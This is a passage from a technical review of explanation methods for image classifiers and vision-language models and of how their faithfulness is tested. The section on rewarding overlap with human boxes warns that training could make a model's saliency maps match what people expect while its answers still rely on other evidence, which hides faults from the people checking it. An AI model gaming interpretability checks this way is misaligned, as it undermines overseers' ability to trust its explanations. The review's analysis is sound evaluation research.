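With $\alpha=0.65$ and $\beta=0.35$, pixels that score high on both maps get extra weight. The combination had a higher target drop than Seg-XRes-CAM in all 17 runs, though not as high as the grid method. Seg-Grad-CAM came first when the top pixels were instead revealed in an empty image, a test in which broad maps do well.

### Concepts built from SAM regions

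All the methods so far explain one picture at a time. Concept discovery looks for patterns that recur across many pictures of a class, such as wheels or stripes, and measures how much each contributes to the classifier's output. An early method, ACE, grouped similar superpixels. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduced HU-MCD, which uses SAM's masks instead of superpixels.

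They segmented 400 training images per class and passed each region through a ResNet-50. To avoid filling in the hidden pixels, they carried the mask through the network's layers and discarded activations that came only from those pixels. They let the first layer use a narrow band around each region, since cutting exactly at SAM's border would have removed information about the region's shape. They then clustered regions with similar activations, and each cluster became a concept, described by several directions in the network's feature space.

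Allowing several directions per concept matters because a network's features often don't align with just one. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), which introduced the underlying mathematics, reports that an earlier method needed 30 times as many single-direction concepts to explain the same share of a classifier's behaviour.

For an image with features $\phi$ and a class with weights $w$, the class score divides into one part for each concept and a remainder:

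$$w\cdot\phi=\sum_l w\cdot\phi_l+w\cdot\phi_\perp$$

The remainder $\phi_\perp$ contains what none of the concepts capture, so HU-MCD gives an estimate of the third mismatch, features that follow no region. In Grobrügge and colleagues' illustrative example, the concepts had a completeness of 0.66 out of 1, so by this measure about a third of what the classifier used for the class lay outside them. LIME and Shapley methods give no comparable figure because they divide the output only among the regions they receive.

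People found these concepts easier to recognise. In a study with 41 participants, each question showed a highlighted region and five groups of example regions, and participants chose the group it belonged to. They were right in 70% of cases with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. This confirms that the groups are coherent to people, which is likely when the regions come from a segmenter trained on human outlines. But the study doesn't test whether the classifier groups the regions the same way.

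To test faithfulness, Grobrügge and colleagues hid or revealed concepts in order of importance on 500 images from ten classes. HU-MCD did better than both other methods when the researchers hid concepts, and at least as well as MCD when they revealed them. The researchers left out regions that matched the remainder best, assuming these carried little meaning. That assumption needs checking when the remainder is as large as in their example, because the regions left out may be the ones where the classifier's evidence differs most from human categories.

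The method also found a possible shortcut. One of the concepts for "tailed frog" consisted of human hands, presumably because people often hold frogs when they photograph them. This concept shows that hands recur in the pictures of this class. Its share of the class score would indicate whether the classifier relies on them, but Grobrügge and colleagues do not report it.

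## Systems that point to their own evidence

Some systems output regions together with the answer, so nobody has to compute a separate explanation. A user may assume that the system used those regions to reach its answer. Whether that is true depends on how the system produced the regions and whether it did so before or after determining the answer.

### Part-prototype classifiers

ProtoPNet, a classifier from 2019, builds its explanation into the calculation of the score. During training it stores a set of prototypes, each of which is the feature vector of one patch in a training image. To classify a new photograph, it computes a feature vector $z$ for every cell of a coarse grid and compares each one with every prototype $p_j$. The best-matching cell determines the prototype's similarity $g_j$, and the class score is a weighted sum of the similarities:

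$$g_j=\max_z\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon},\qquad S_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,g_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. Suppose "Labrador" has two prototypes, a muzzle and an ear, each with a weight of 1, and their similarities are 3.0 and 1.5. Together they add 4.5 to the Labrador score. The explanation shows the new dog's muzzle next to the muzzle it matched in a training image.

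These similarities produce the score, but the two displayed patches may not show what was similar. Each feature vector depends on a larger part of the image than its own cell, so pixels outside the displayed patch can contribute. Two vectors can also be close for reasons that a person cannot see. Tests published in 2021 showed that noise too faint to notice, and ordinary JPEG compression, could change ProtoPNet's similarities. A later system, PIP-Net, learns to assign the same prototype to differently altered copies of a patch. This should bring the network's measure of similarity closer to a person's judgment, but doesn't guarantee agreement.

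### Crops fed back into the model

In a vision-language model (VLM), an image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens, vectors that each correspond to a patch of the picture. A language model processes these together with the question and writes its response one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token can depend only on earlier ones, so a region that the model outputs can influence its answer only if it comes before the answer.

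In some systems, the model proposes a box, and software enlarges that part of the image and gives the crop back to the model as a further input. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such zoomed-in views as a common strategy in "thinking with images". A crop can supply detail that the model lacked, such as small lettering. If the model only writes the coordinates of a box, it can use those numbers when generating later tokens, but it doesn't get a closer view.

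A crop that could have influenced the answer may still have had no effect. The full picture usually remains in the input, so a model that crops the dog's head and then answers "Labrador" may have relied on the full picture instead. One could test this by replacing the crop with one of the guitar and leaving everything else unchanged. If the answer stays the same, the crop of the head wasn't necessary.

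### Attention to the right region, and a wrong answer

Attention passes information between tokens. In each layer, every token assigns weights to the tokens before it and takes in information from them in proportion to those weights. Software can display the weights on the visual tokens as a heatmap. The heatmap doesn't go back into the model, so it doesn't influence the answer, although the patches it marks may have.

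In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used attention to study why VLMs give wrong answers when the evidence is in the picture. They took questions from VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence, and compared each layer's attention inside and outside the boxes. Shallow layers attended mostly to the question. Deeper layers concentrated on the boxed evidence, even when the answer was wrong. In one case, the model wrongly connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

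Liu and colleagues then tried to make the models use this evidence. They selected the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the human boxes, which took only about 100 examples. For a new question, they averaged the attention in these layers, removed isolated bright patches and smoothed the result into a mask $\tilde e$. They used it to darken the rest of the image $I$:

$$\hat I=\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde e\big)\,I$$

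With $\alpha = 0.5$, a pixel that gets no attention keeps half its brightness. The model then answered the question from the darkened image. On four sets of questions about text in documents and photographs, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models.

For four of the eight models, however, the mask came from a different model. Extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 caused memory problems, so Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL's attention instead. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT model had the largest gain, 11.1 points, but its mask came from a model that already scored far higher on these questions. The four models that used their own attention gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points, a clear improvement that supports the claim that their attention located useful evidence.

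It's less clear that the models had recognised the evidence and then failed to act on it. A large attention weight shows where a layer could take information from, but not how much that information changed the output. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2027) tested the effect directly in *EviAnchor* by replacing the visual tokens' internal states, a few layers at a time, with states from a blank image. This changed the model's decisions most in the early and middle layers. It had little effect in the late layers, and by then most of the visual information had already passed into the tokens that produce the answer.

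Liu and colleagues give layers 16 to 26 as an example of deep layers that concentrate on the evidence. Jia and colleagues report that, in a model with 32 layers, the image's direct influence weakens from layer 16 onwards. The maps that best match human boxes may thus come from layers where the image no longer has much direct influence. The gains from darkening are consistent with this, because darkening the image changes the input to every layer, including the early ones.

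### Tracing evidence through the reasoning

Many VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, so an image patch can influence the answer through the words it prompts. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that an attribution method can miss a lot if it ignores these indirect routes. In one example, the important evidence was an officer's cap, which ranked 164th of 176 patches by its direct contribution to the answer and 51st when they followed only the strongest path. When they added up all the paths, through words such as "wearing" and "badge", it ranked 2nd.

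Their method, VTRACE, first gives each pair of tokens a score $W_{ij}$ for how much token $i$ contributed to the later token $j$. After scaling the scores, it adds up paths of every length:

$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\gamma^3W^3+\dots=(\mathbf I-\gamma W)^{-1}-\mathbf I$$

Here $\mathbf I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. Suppose the cap contributes 0.02 to the answer directly and 0.3 to each of three reasoning words, each of which contributes 0.4 to the answer. Each indirect path then contributes $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, so with $\gamma = 1$ the cap's total contribution is $0.02 + 3 \times 0.12 = 0.38$.

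A second problem arises when image and text tokens share one ranking. A model had correctly counted two dogs, but two earlier methods put no image patch among the ten most important tokens. Option letters and punctuation took up much of the list. Yuan and colleagues corrected the balance by measuring how far the log-probability of the response dropped when they masked all the image tokens ($D_I$), all the text tokens ($D_T$) or both ($D_{IT}$). The image's share is its Shapley value in a game with two players:

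$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\big(D_I+D_{IT}-D_T\big)$$

If the three drops are 2, 3 and 4, the image gets 1.5 and the text 2.5. VTRACE then rescales the image scores so that the image and text totals have this ratio. In the dog example, seven image patches moved into the top ten.

Yuan and colleagues tested the combined rankings on six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B. VTRACE improved on the best earlier results by 7.1% in insertion tests and 18.0% in deletion tests. Most of the improvement came from the indirect paths. Removing them lowered the insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the rescaling lowered it only to 0.602. Their examples did show image evidence ranked too low relative to text, but correcting this directly made little difference to the test scores.

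The main tests explained the whole response, including the reasoning, so a patch can rank high because the model mentioned it, even if the mention was irrelevant to the answer. EAGLE, a method from 2025, lets the user choose which words to explain. It searches greedily for a few regions that make those words likely when shown and unlikely when hidden, much as Chen and colleagues did for object detectors. It also estimates how much each word depends on the image and how much on the preceding text.

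### Rewarding overlap with human boxes

If a VLM's maps often miss the relevant region, a developer could train the model until they hit it. Gong and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and training favours those with the highest rewards. Part of the reward was the share of the map that fell inside a human-drawn box:

$$r=\frac{\text{saliency inside the box}}{\text{saliency in the whole image}}$$

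Correct answers and the right format also earned rewards. The map adds up each visual token's direct contribution to the output, as passed on through the reasoning, and discards negative values. Gong and colleagues used 8,080 questions with boxes. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Training | Saliency inside the box | Highest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added training | 19.26% | 24.49% |
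| Examples of written reasoning | 23.65% | 29.04% |
| Reinforcement learning without the overlap reward | 25.32% | 32.58% |
| The full method, Saliency-R1 | 30.08% | 38.63% |

The share of saliency inside the box rose by 10.82 percentage points, but 6.06 of those came without any reward for overlap. After the full training, the point of highest saliency still fell outside the box in 61% of cases.

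Gong and colleagues argue that the reward makes the model's reasoning more faithful, because a model that reasons faithfully looks at the regions relevant to the question. Their accuracy results give this some support. Across nine benchmarks, the full method scored an average of 1.5 points higher than training without the overlap reward. A version rewarded only for overlap, not for correct answers, came within 0.6 points of the full method. These gains would be hard to explain if the training had changed only the maps.

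But making the model use the image better doesn't make the map a more accurate account of what the model uses. Training can raise the reward by making the model depend more on the boxed region. It can also raise the reward just as much by moving the direct contributions into the box while information from elsewhere still reaches the answer by routes that the map doesn't count. This is possible because the image encoder mixes information between patches, so a visual token at the dog's position can carry information about the snow around it.

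For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a human-drawn box would surround the animal, so a map that correctly marked the snow would earn almost no reward. If a VLM trained this way still used the snow, people checking its maps would no longer see the fault. The reward also penalises useful context, as the leakage score of Sakib and colleagues does.

Gong and colleagues checked their maps with deletion and insertion tests, and the maps did as well as or better than most earlier methods. They ran these tests on the 3-billion-parameter model before the training. Because the training rewarded the model for changing those maps, the results don't show how well the maps would do afterwards. For the trained model, the reported measure was overlap with human boxes, which the training had rewarded.

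A better test would compare the model before and after training. Researchers could hide the boxed region in one set of images and everything outside the box in another, then count how many answers change in each set. If the answers depend more on the box after training, the reward has changed what the model uses. If only the maps have moved, the model has learned to produce the maps people expect, but its answers still depend on the same parts of the image.

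### Boxes added after the answer

*Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) uses a separate detector to add its boxes. The system decides whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. A language model splits the sentence into simple claims. Two VLMs then judge the full sentence and the claims in several ways, producing 12 candidate labels, each with a written justification. A small classifier chooses the final label using the candidate labels, their probabilities and how far they agree. It receives neither the image nor the justifications. The final label was correct for 80.3% of the test examples.

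The software generates the boxes after that. It takes the candidate that gives the final label the highest probability, and another language model picks a phrase from that candidate's justification. Grounding DINO, the text-guided detector, then searches the image for what the phrase describes. If the label is "undecided", there is no box.

The label was fixed before the detector ran, so the box can't have influenced it. The box illustrates one candidate's justification, which the final classifier never used. The VLMs may well have used what is in the box, but the detector would find it in the photograph even if they hadn't.

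Vethiappan and colleagues compared the boxes with human boxes on 2,500 examples for each of the two labels that get boxes. The best box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with a human box in 83.7% of cases. The human boxes mark things named in the photographs' captions, and the researchers acknowledge that agreement with these boxes only approximates correctness. The result is good evidence that the detector finds what the phrase names.

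### Editing what the model cites

When a VLM names its evidence in words, researchers can change the named thing in the image and ask again. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) automated this for 120 pairs of images and questions. Each VLM answered before explaining, so the explanation could not influence the answer. A language model identified the visual feature that the explanation cited and wrote an editing instruction, such as turning a yellow traffic light green. An image generator made the edit, and the VLM answered and explained again.

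A language model judged each test, giving one point if the new answer fitted the edit and another if the new explanation reflected it. A VLM's score was the share of tests in which it earned both points. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with 0.674, and Llama 3.2 Vision scored lowest with 0.435. Between 29% and 40% of the new answers did not fit the edit, depending on the model.

The choice of judge affected the scores about as much as the choice of VLM. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model that wrote the edits and judged the results, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.674 to 0.555, about the same as the scores of Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL3 in the main comparison. Changing the image generator moved the score by at most 0.03.

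The test can also miss duplicated evidence, such as a firefighter's hose when the uniform alone would be enough. An edit can also change too much. The instructions call for a single change, but one of their examples turns a male firefighter into a woman and replaces his hose with a cello. If the new explanation mentions the cello, that shows only that the model detected it.

### Chest X-rays and a system that never sees them

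A well-placed region does not show that a model used the image if the model would give the same answer without it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was an image classifier that received only the X-ray.

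MedGemma-27B-text, one of the two text-only systems, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly. Two VLMs did worse, at 47.9% and 46.6%. On the 452 questions for which radiologists had marked the finding in the image, the text-only system scored 91.8%, which was 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate VLM overall. The finding was present in every one of these images, so a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the text-only system scored well because it answered "yes" to most questions about findings.

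The ranking was different on questions that do require the image. Lotfinia and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". A system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The text-only system scored 53.0% and Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4%. In a separate comparison on 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

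To find out which systems used the image, Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question and swapped in another patient's X-ray. When the new X-ray reversed the correct answer, three VLMs and the image classifier changed between 48% and 60% of their previously correct answers. When the correct answer stayed the same, they changed between 18% and 26%. These four systems used the image, but they kept about half of the answers that the new image contradicted. A fourth VLM changed its answers about equally often in both cases. The fifth, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to everything. Even a perfect box drawn around the pneumonia by a detector would be unrelated to how the model reached that answer.

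Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that the radiologists had marked. For comparison, they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The table shows how many correct answers changed:

| System | Marked region hidden | Comparison area hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
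| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Image classifier (RAD-DINO) | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Covering the comparison area shows how often a black rectangle alone changes an answer. The correct answer to all 452 questions was "yes", but when the three VLMs in the table were given random noise or a photograph of a cat, they said "no" whenever they answered. Anything that makes the X-ray look less like an X-ray may therefore push them towards "no". For Qwen3-VL-32B, covering the marked region changed answers only 4 percentage points more often than covering the comparison area.

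A system can use the image and still have a low number in the first column. The image classifier received only the image, and it followed the swapped X-rays better than any of the VLMs, yet hiding the marked region changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. It may rely on signs elsewhere in the chest. Some findings also had more than one marked region, and only one was hidden at a time.

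## Testing whether the highlighted regions drive the prediction

Hiding one marked area, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with X-rays, tests a single region. Most explanation methods rank all the regions of an image, so researchers usually test the whole ranking by hiding or revealing regions in order. The results depend partly on choices unrelated to the model.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion tests reveal or hide the regions from most to least important. Plotting the class probability after each step gives one curve for each test. Rashid and colleagues define the areas under the two curves as

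$$\text{AUC}^+=\int_0^1 u\big(S^{[q]}\big)\,dq,\qquad \text{AUC}^-=\int_0^1 u\big(V\setminus S^{[q]}\big)\,dq$$

Here $V$ is the whole image, $S^{[q]}$ is its top-ranked fraction $q$, and $u(S)$ is the output when only $S$ is visible. A good ranking should have a large insertion area and a small deletion area.

In the invented example of the dog, the guitar and the background, the score for "Labrador" was $0.05 + 0.45D + 0.10G + 0.20DB$. Suppose a method ranks the dog first, the background second and the guitar third. The insertion outputs are 0.05, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80. With equal steps and straight lines between the points, the area is

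$$\frac13\left(\frac{0.05}{2}+0.50+0.70+\frac{0.80}{2}\right)\approx 0.54$$

The reverse order (guitar, background, dog) gives 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.80, with an area of about 0.24. Deleting the dog, then the background, then the guitar produces the same four images in reverse, so the deletion area for the first ranking is also 0.24. With the same fill-in, a ranking's deletion score always equals the insertion score of the reversed ranking. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which presents a method for learning an importance ranking, also reports the insertion area minus the deletion area, which compares a ranking with its own reverse.

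In practice the steps are small. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) tested saliency methods on 500 images by replacing 1.8% of the pixels at a time with heavily blurred ones. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns against comparing curves from models that differ in calibration, meaning how closely their probabilities match their accuracy. An overconfident model can have a larger insertion area than a less confident one even if the two explanations are equally good, so the paper normalises the areas.

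The curves test only the order of the regions. *DeepFaith* (2025) distinguishes such tests from those that check the attribution values. One test of the values, faithfulness correlation, hides random sets of regions and compares the drop in output with the sum of the hidden regions' attributions. Even exact Shapley values don't always match these drops. Hiding the guitar and the background lowers the output by 0.30, but their Shapley values sum to 0.20, because the background's bonus depends on the dog.

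### How the cut can reverse a ranking

Suppose again that either half of the dog has the same effect on this classifier as the whole dog, and that we have two pixel maps. Map A gives high scores to the whole dog, lower scores to the background and the lowest to the guitar. Map B gives very high scores to the dog's front half, followed in descending order by the guitar, the background and the dog's back half. When the software orders regions by their average pixel score, the whole dog comes first in both maps.

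| Map | Insertion, whole dog | Insertion, two halves | Deletion, whole dog | Deletion, two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

When the dog is one region, Map A does better on the insertion test and Map B does better on the deletion test. Both results reverse when the dog is split into two halves. Map B then does better on insertion because it doesn't use an early step on a second half that adds nothing to the score. It does worse on deletion because the back half stays visible until the last step and keeps the score high.

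Region size can also change which map scores higher. The table treats every region as an equal step, but many tests size each step by the region's share of the image's area. If the dog covers 30% of the image, the background 60% and the guitar 10%, the insertion areas for the whole dog become 0.52 for Map A and 0.56 for Map B. Map B now scores higher because the guitar raises the output by 0.10 while adding little area.

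Blücher and colleagues also found these reversals with real classifiers when they varied the fill-in, the number of regions and the model. Benchmarks for segmenters have a related problem. *SUPERVISE* (2026) reports that when the number of superpixels varied, the ranking of superpixel algorithms by how well they follow contours changed much more than their ranking by accuracy.

### When the fill-in hides the differences

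Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared removal methods on breast MRI scans. Their vision transformer sorted scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", and they tested explanations on 116 scans. They replaced patches with an extreme dark or bright value or with the scan's own minimum, or made the transformer ignore them. The table shows deletion areas, where lower is better:

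| Ranking | Black | White | Scan minimum | Patches ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps the position of the gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights. Blacking out patches in a random order did about as well as following any of the explanations. The scores are averages over three classes, so a classifier that gave the same output for every scan would score about 0.33. The black patches therefore probably overwhelmed the classifier early on, regardless of which patches were covered first. When the transformer ignored the patches instead, Grad-CAM beat the random order by 0.176.

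Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the two best methods swapped ranks when the removal strategy changed. The methods' confidence intervals overlap, however, so this is weak evidence of a real change in rank. The results show more clearly that a poor fill-in can make a useful explanation indistinguishable from a random one.

Whether a map targeted a single class also affected its score. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes raised its deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for plain attention maps from the last layer, which don't explain any particular class. Comparing a class-specific map with a general one therefore favours the class-specific map, partly because it has information that the general one lacks.

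### Preservation and deletion checks

A preservation check shows the classifier only the highlighted regions and tests whether the label stays the same. A deletion check hides those regions and tests whether the label changes. These are simple tests of sufficiency and necessity, respectively. They suit methods that select a few regions without ranking the rest, and they don't require plotting a curve. The two checks can rank methods differently, as they did when Knab and colleagues compared SAM with watershed.

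Checking only whether the top label changes ignores how far the output moved. In the photograph of the dog with the guitar, Inception rated "electric guitar" only slightly above "acoustic guitar", so a small shift could change the top label. When a classifier gives its top label a probability near 1, that probability could fall by half without changing the label. A method can therefore do better on photographs where the top probabilities are close without having found better evidence.

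Knab and colleagues removed regions until the label changed and used the area under the confidence curve up to that point as their score. The average areas reached 1.61. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the horizontal axis must measure something other than the fraction of the image removed, presumably the number of removal steps. Their scores therefore aren't comparable with ordinary deletion areas, which can't exceed 1.

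### Performance information curves

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested XRAI with two kinds of performance information curve, the softmax curve and the accuracy curve. At each stage of sharpening the blurred photograph, they saved the image in WebP format and divided its file size by that of the original photograph. The horizontal axis shows this ratio, which roughly measures how much information the image contains.

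The accuracy curve shows, on the vertical axis, the share of images that the classifier gets right. The softmax curve shows the probability of the original label divided by the probability of that label for the unblurred photograph. Blur avoids the sharp border that a flat fill-in creates.

Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size because plotting against area penalises coherent regions. If two methods each restore 5% of the pixels, scattered pixels can trace the outline of a whole cat, while a single connected region may contain only a patch of fur. The outline gives the classifier more information, so the scattered map scores higher for the same area.

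Measuring information by file size also introduces a bias towards connected, smooth regions like those from XRAI. Sharp isolated pixels on a blurred background are hard to compress, so a grainy map increases file size quickly. A smooth piece of sky adds few bytes, so a map can include it with little penalty even if it doesn't affect the classifier's prediction. If the classifier relies on fine texture, a map that correctly restores the texture is penalised for the larger file.

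The published scores include two useful controls, a random map and an edge detector that never uses the classifier. These are the areas for ResNet-50, where higher is better:

| Map | Softmax curve | Accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 |
| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.473 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 |

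The edge detector beat integrated gradients on the accuracy curve, although it uses no information about the network, so a high score can come from restoring pixels that would help almost any classifier. On the Inception network, however, it did worse than integrated gradients on both curves. Kapishnikov and colleagues defend their curves on the grounds that the rankings agree with visual impressions and localisation tests. This agreement is better evidence that the curves measure plausibility than that they measure faithfulness.

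### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a way to detect maps that don't depend on the model. They gradually replaced the learned values in a network's layers with random ones and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned. Some popular methods produced similar maps for trained and random networks. A second version of the check trains a network on shuffled labels, as in the test of XRAI's pixel scores on handwritten digits.

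A map that fails the check, as an edge detector's would, depends too little on the trained model. But passing doesn't show that the marked regions affect the output. A program that used the network's weights to generate a random map would pass easily, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed.

SLIC and SAM draw the same outlines on an image whichever classifier is being explained, so two explanations can look alike even when the region scores have changed. Researchers should compare the scores or the order of the regions instead of the pictures. Knab and colleagues randomised the model and counted how often the explanation then led to a different prediction. With ordinary LIME, this happened for 74 of 100 images with SAM and for 67 to 70 with the older segmenters. The choice of segmenter made little difference, but this test does not measure whether SAM's regions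 were better explanations.

### Retraining after removal

Deletion tests run a classifier on damaged images of a kind that may not have been in its training data. Hooker and colleagues (2019) addressed this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how far its accuracy fell. A large fall means the removed pixels contained information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods did about as well in this test as random rankings.

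ROAR removes the highlighted regions and retrains the network, so it measures what information remains in the dataset rather than what the original network used. If an explanation correctly shows that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow, and researchers remove the snow from all the photographs, a new network may learn to recognise the animals instead. Accuracy then stays high, and the correct explanation gets a bad score.

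A network retrained on images with pixels removed can also learn to recognise objects from the outlines of the holes. ROAD, the method from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, reduces this problem by filling in the removed pixels based on their neighbours and adding a little noise. It also tests the original network without retraining, which takes much less computing time. Like other fill-in methods, it can still restore traces of the object.

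Tests with and without retraining can favour different methods, as they did when Hartley and colleagues compared SWAG with an unpooled pixel map. The test without retraining evaluates a fixed network on unfamiliar images, while the test with retraining evaluates a series of new networks, so neither result simply corrects the other.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a model whose evidence they know. One example is the artificial linear model of Rashid and colleagues, whose output is the visible fraction of the object. Its best possible scores are also known. If the object covers a fraction $g$ of the image, a perfect ranking has

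$$\text{AUC}^+=1-\frac g2,\qquad \text{AUC}^-=\frac g2$$

and a random one averages 0.5 on both. For an object that covers 20% of the image, the best insertion score is 0.90 and the best deletion score is 0.10. For one that covers 60%, they are 0.70 and 0.30. Nobody usually knows these limits for a real classifier, so an insertion score of 0.70 could be perfect for one photograph and poor for another.

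A method that fails this test is unlikely to be reliable on harder cases. But without interactions in the model, the test can't reveal whether a method misses duplicated evidence. It also can't be used on methods like Grad-CAM, which need a neural network.

*FunnyBirds*, a dataset that Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, contains cartoon birds that a graphics program assembles from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The combination of parts determines the species. To remove a beak, researchers draw the same bird again without one, which leaves no hole to fill in. They can then compare each part's effect on the classifier's output with the score that an explanation gives that part.

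The graphics program records which parts are in a picture, but not which ones the trained classifier uses. If the beak and the tail each identify a species, the classifier might rely on either, and removing one may have no effect. Researchers therefore still have to remove parts in combination to find out what the classifier depends on. A good result on cartoon birds, whose parts have exact borders, also may not hold for photographs, where the evidence could be a texture or the lighting.

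### Methods that optimise their own test

Some methods search for the order of regions that gives the best or nearly best insertion or deletion score. In the invented example, the order dog, guitar, background has the lowest deletion area of the six possible orders, at 0.21. It puts the background last, even though hiding the background in the full photograph lowers the model's score by 0.20, twice as much as hiding the guitar. The order with the best test result can therefore be a misleading guide to the effect of individual regions.

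One hundred regions can be deleted in about $10^{158}$ different orders. A search can find some that score well because of the fill-in or the shape of the holes, and these will score well again in a test that uses the same fill-in and regions. Boubekki and colleagues found such an order when they searched on a bird photograph. If a method optimises the deletion score, its lead over other methods on that score mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

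A method that only resembles its test still has an advantage, though a smaller one. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues that some measures mainly reflect how similar an explanation method is to the evaluation. LIME and deletion tests, for instance, both hide parts of an input and measure how the output changes. In the segmentation benchmark by Sakib and colleagues, the grid-masking method ranked first on target drops, a deletion measure, but last on insertion. Its insertion gain was 0.097 on one dataset and 0.031 on the other, compared with 0.281 and 0.123 for Seg-Grad-CAM.

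A fairer comparison would use a different fill-in and a different segmentation from those used in the search. *PhaseWin* (2026), which presents a faster way to search for the order of regions, reports insertion and deletion areas as its main evidence of faithfulness. *Learn to Rank* averages its results over black, average-colour and blurred fill-ins, so no single fill-in decides the outcome. But an average can hide the fact that a method does well with only one fill-in, so reporting the results separately would be more informative.

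### Do the measures agree?

Earlier work had found that faithfulness measures can disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular measures correlated weakly with each other, and the best method on one was often the worst on another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that can beat leading methods on existing measures.

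A useless map could do well on one common measure, which multiplies the photograph by the map and records how much the class score drops. A map that gives almost every pixel the highest value leaves the photograph nearly unchanged, so the drop is close to zero, which counts as a good result. A deletion curve would be less vulnerable to this because it depends on the order in which pixels are removed.

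Some disagreement between tests is unavoidable. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that any two of three faithfulness measures can rank explanations differently, and argues that the choice of measure therefore needs to be justified. In the invented example, with the dog as one region, insertion and deletion disagree even though both describe the classifier correctly. The insertion score is better when the background is ranked second, because the background adds 0.20 once the dog is visible. The deletion score is better when the guitar is ranked second, because the background adds nothing once the dog is gone.

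*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), a comparison on scanned documents, found more agreement. It tested 13 explanation methods with 17 measures, four models and eight datasets, grouping the input into words and image patches and correlating the rankings that the measures produced. Several faithfulness measures agreed strongly, including faithfulness correlation and measures based on removing features in order. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the others. Infidelity compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the actual change when noise alters the input. Monotonicity checks whether the output keeps rising as features are added from least to most important.

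Saifullah and colleagues call the two outliers unreliable, partly because these outliers barely distinguished between methods. This is a reasonable inference, but agreement among the rest doesn't prove them right. Most of them replace features and observe the output, so an unsuitable replacement could skew their results in the same way. Occlusion, which also works this way, came out as the most faithful method overall.

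How closely the measures agree also depends on how researchers pool the results. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from the explanations, tests it on new data and ranks the methods by the results. When all datasets and models were pooled, these rankings had a correlation of 0.12 with infidelity and 0.63 with faithfulness correlation. Within a single dataset, model and data split, where someone would choose between methods, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.45. The new measure also estimates how well any sum of separate contributions could describe the model, so researchers can distinguish a poor explanation from a model with strong interactions.

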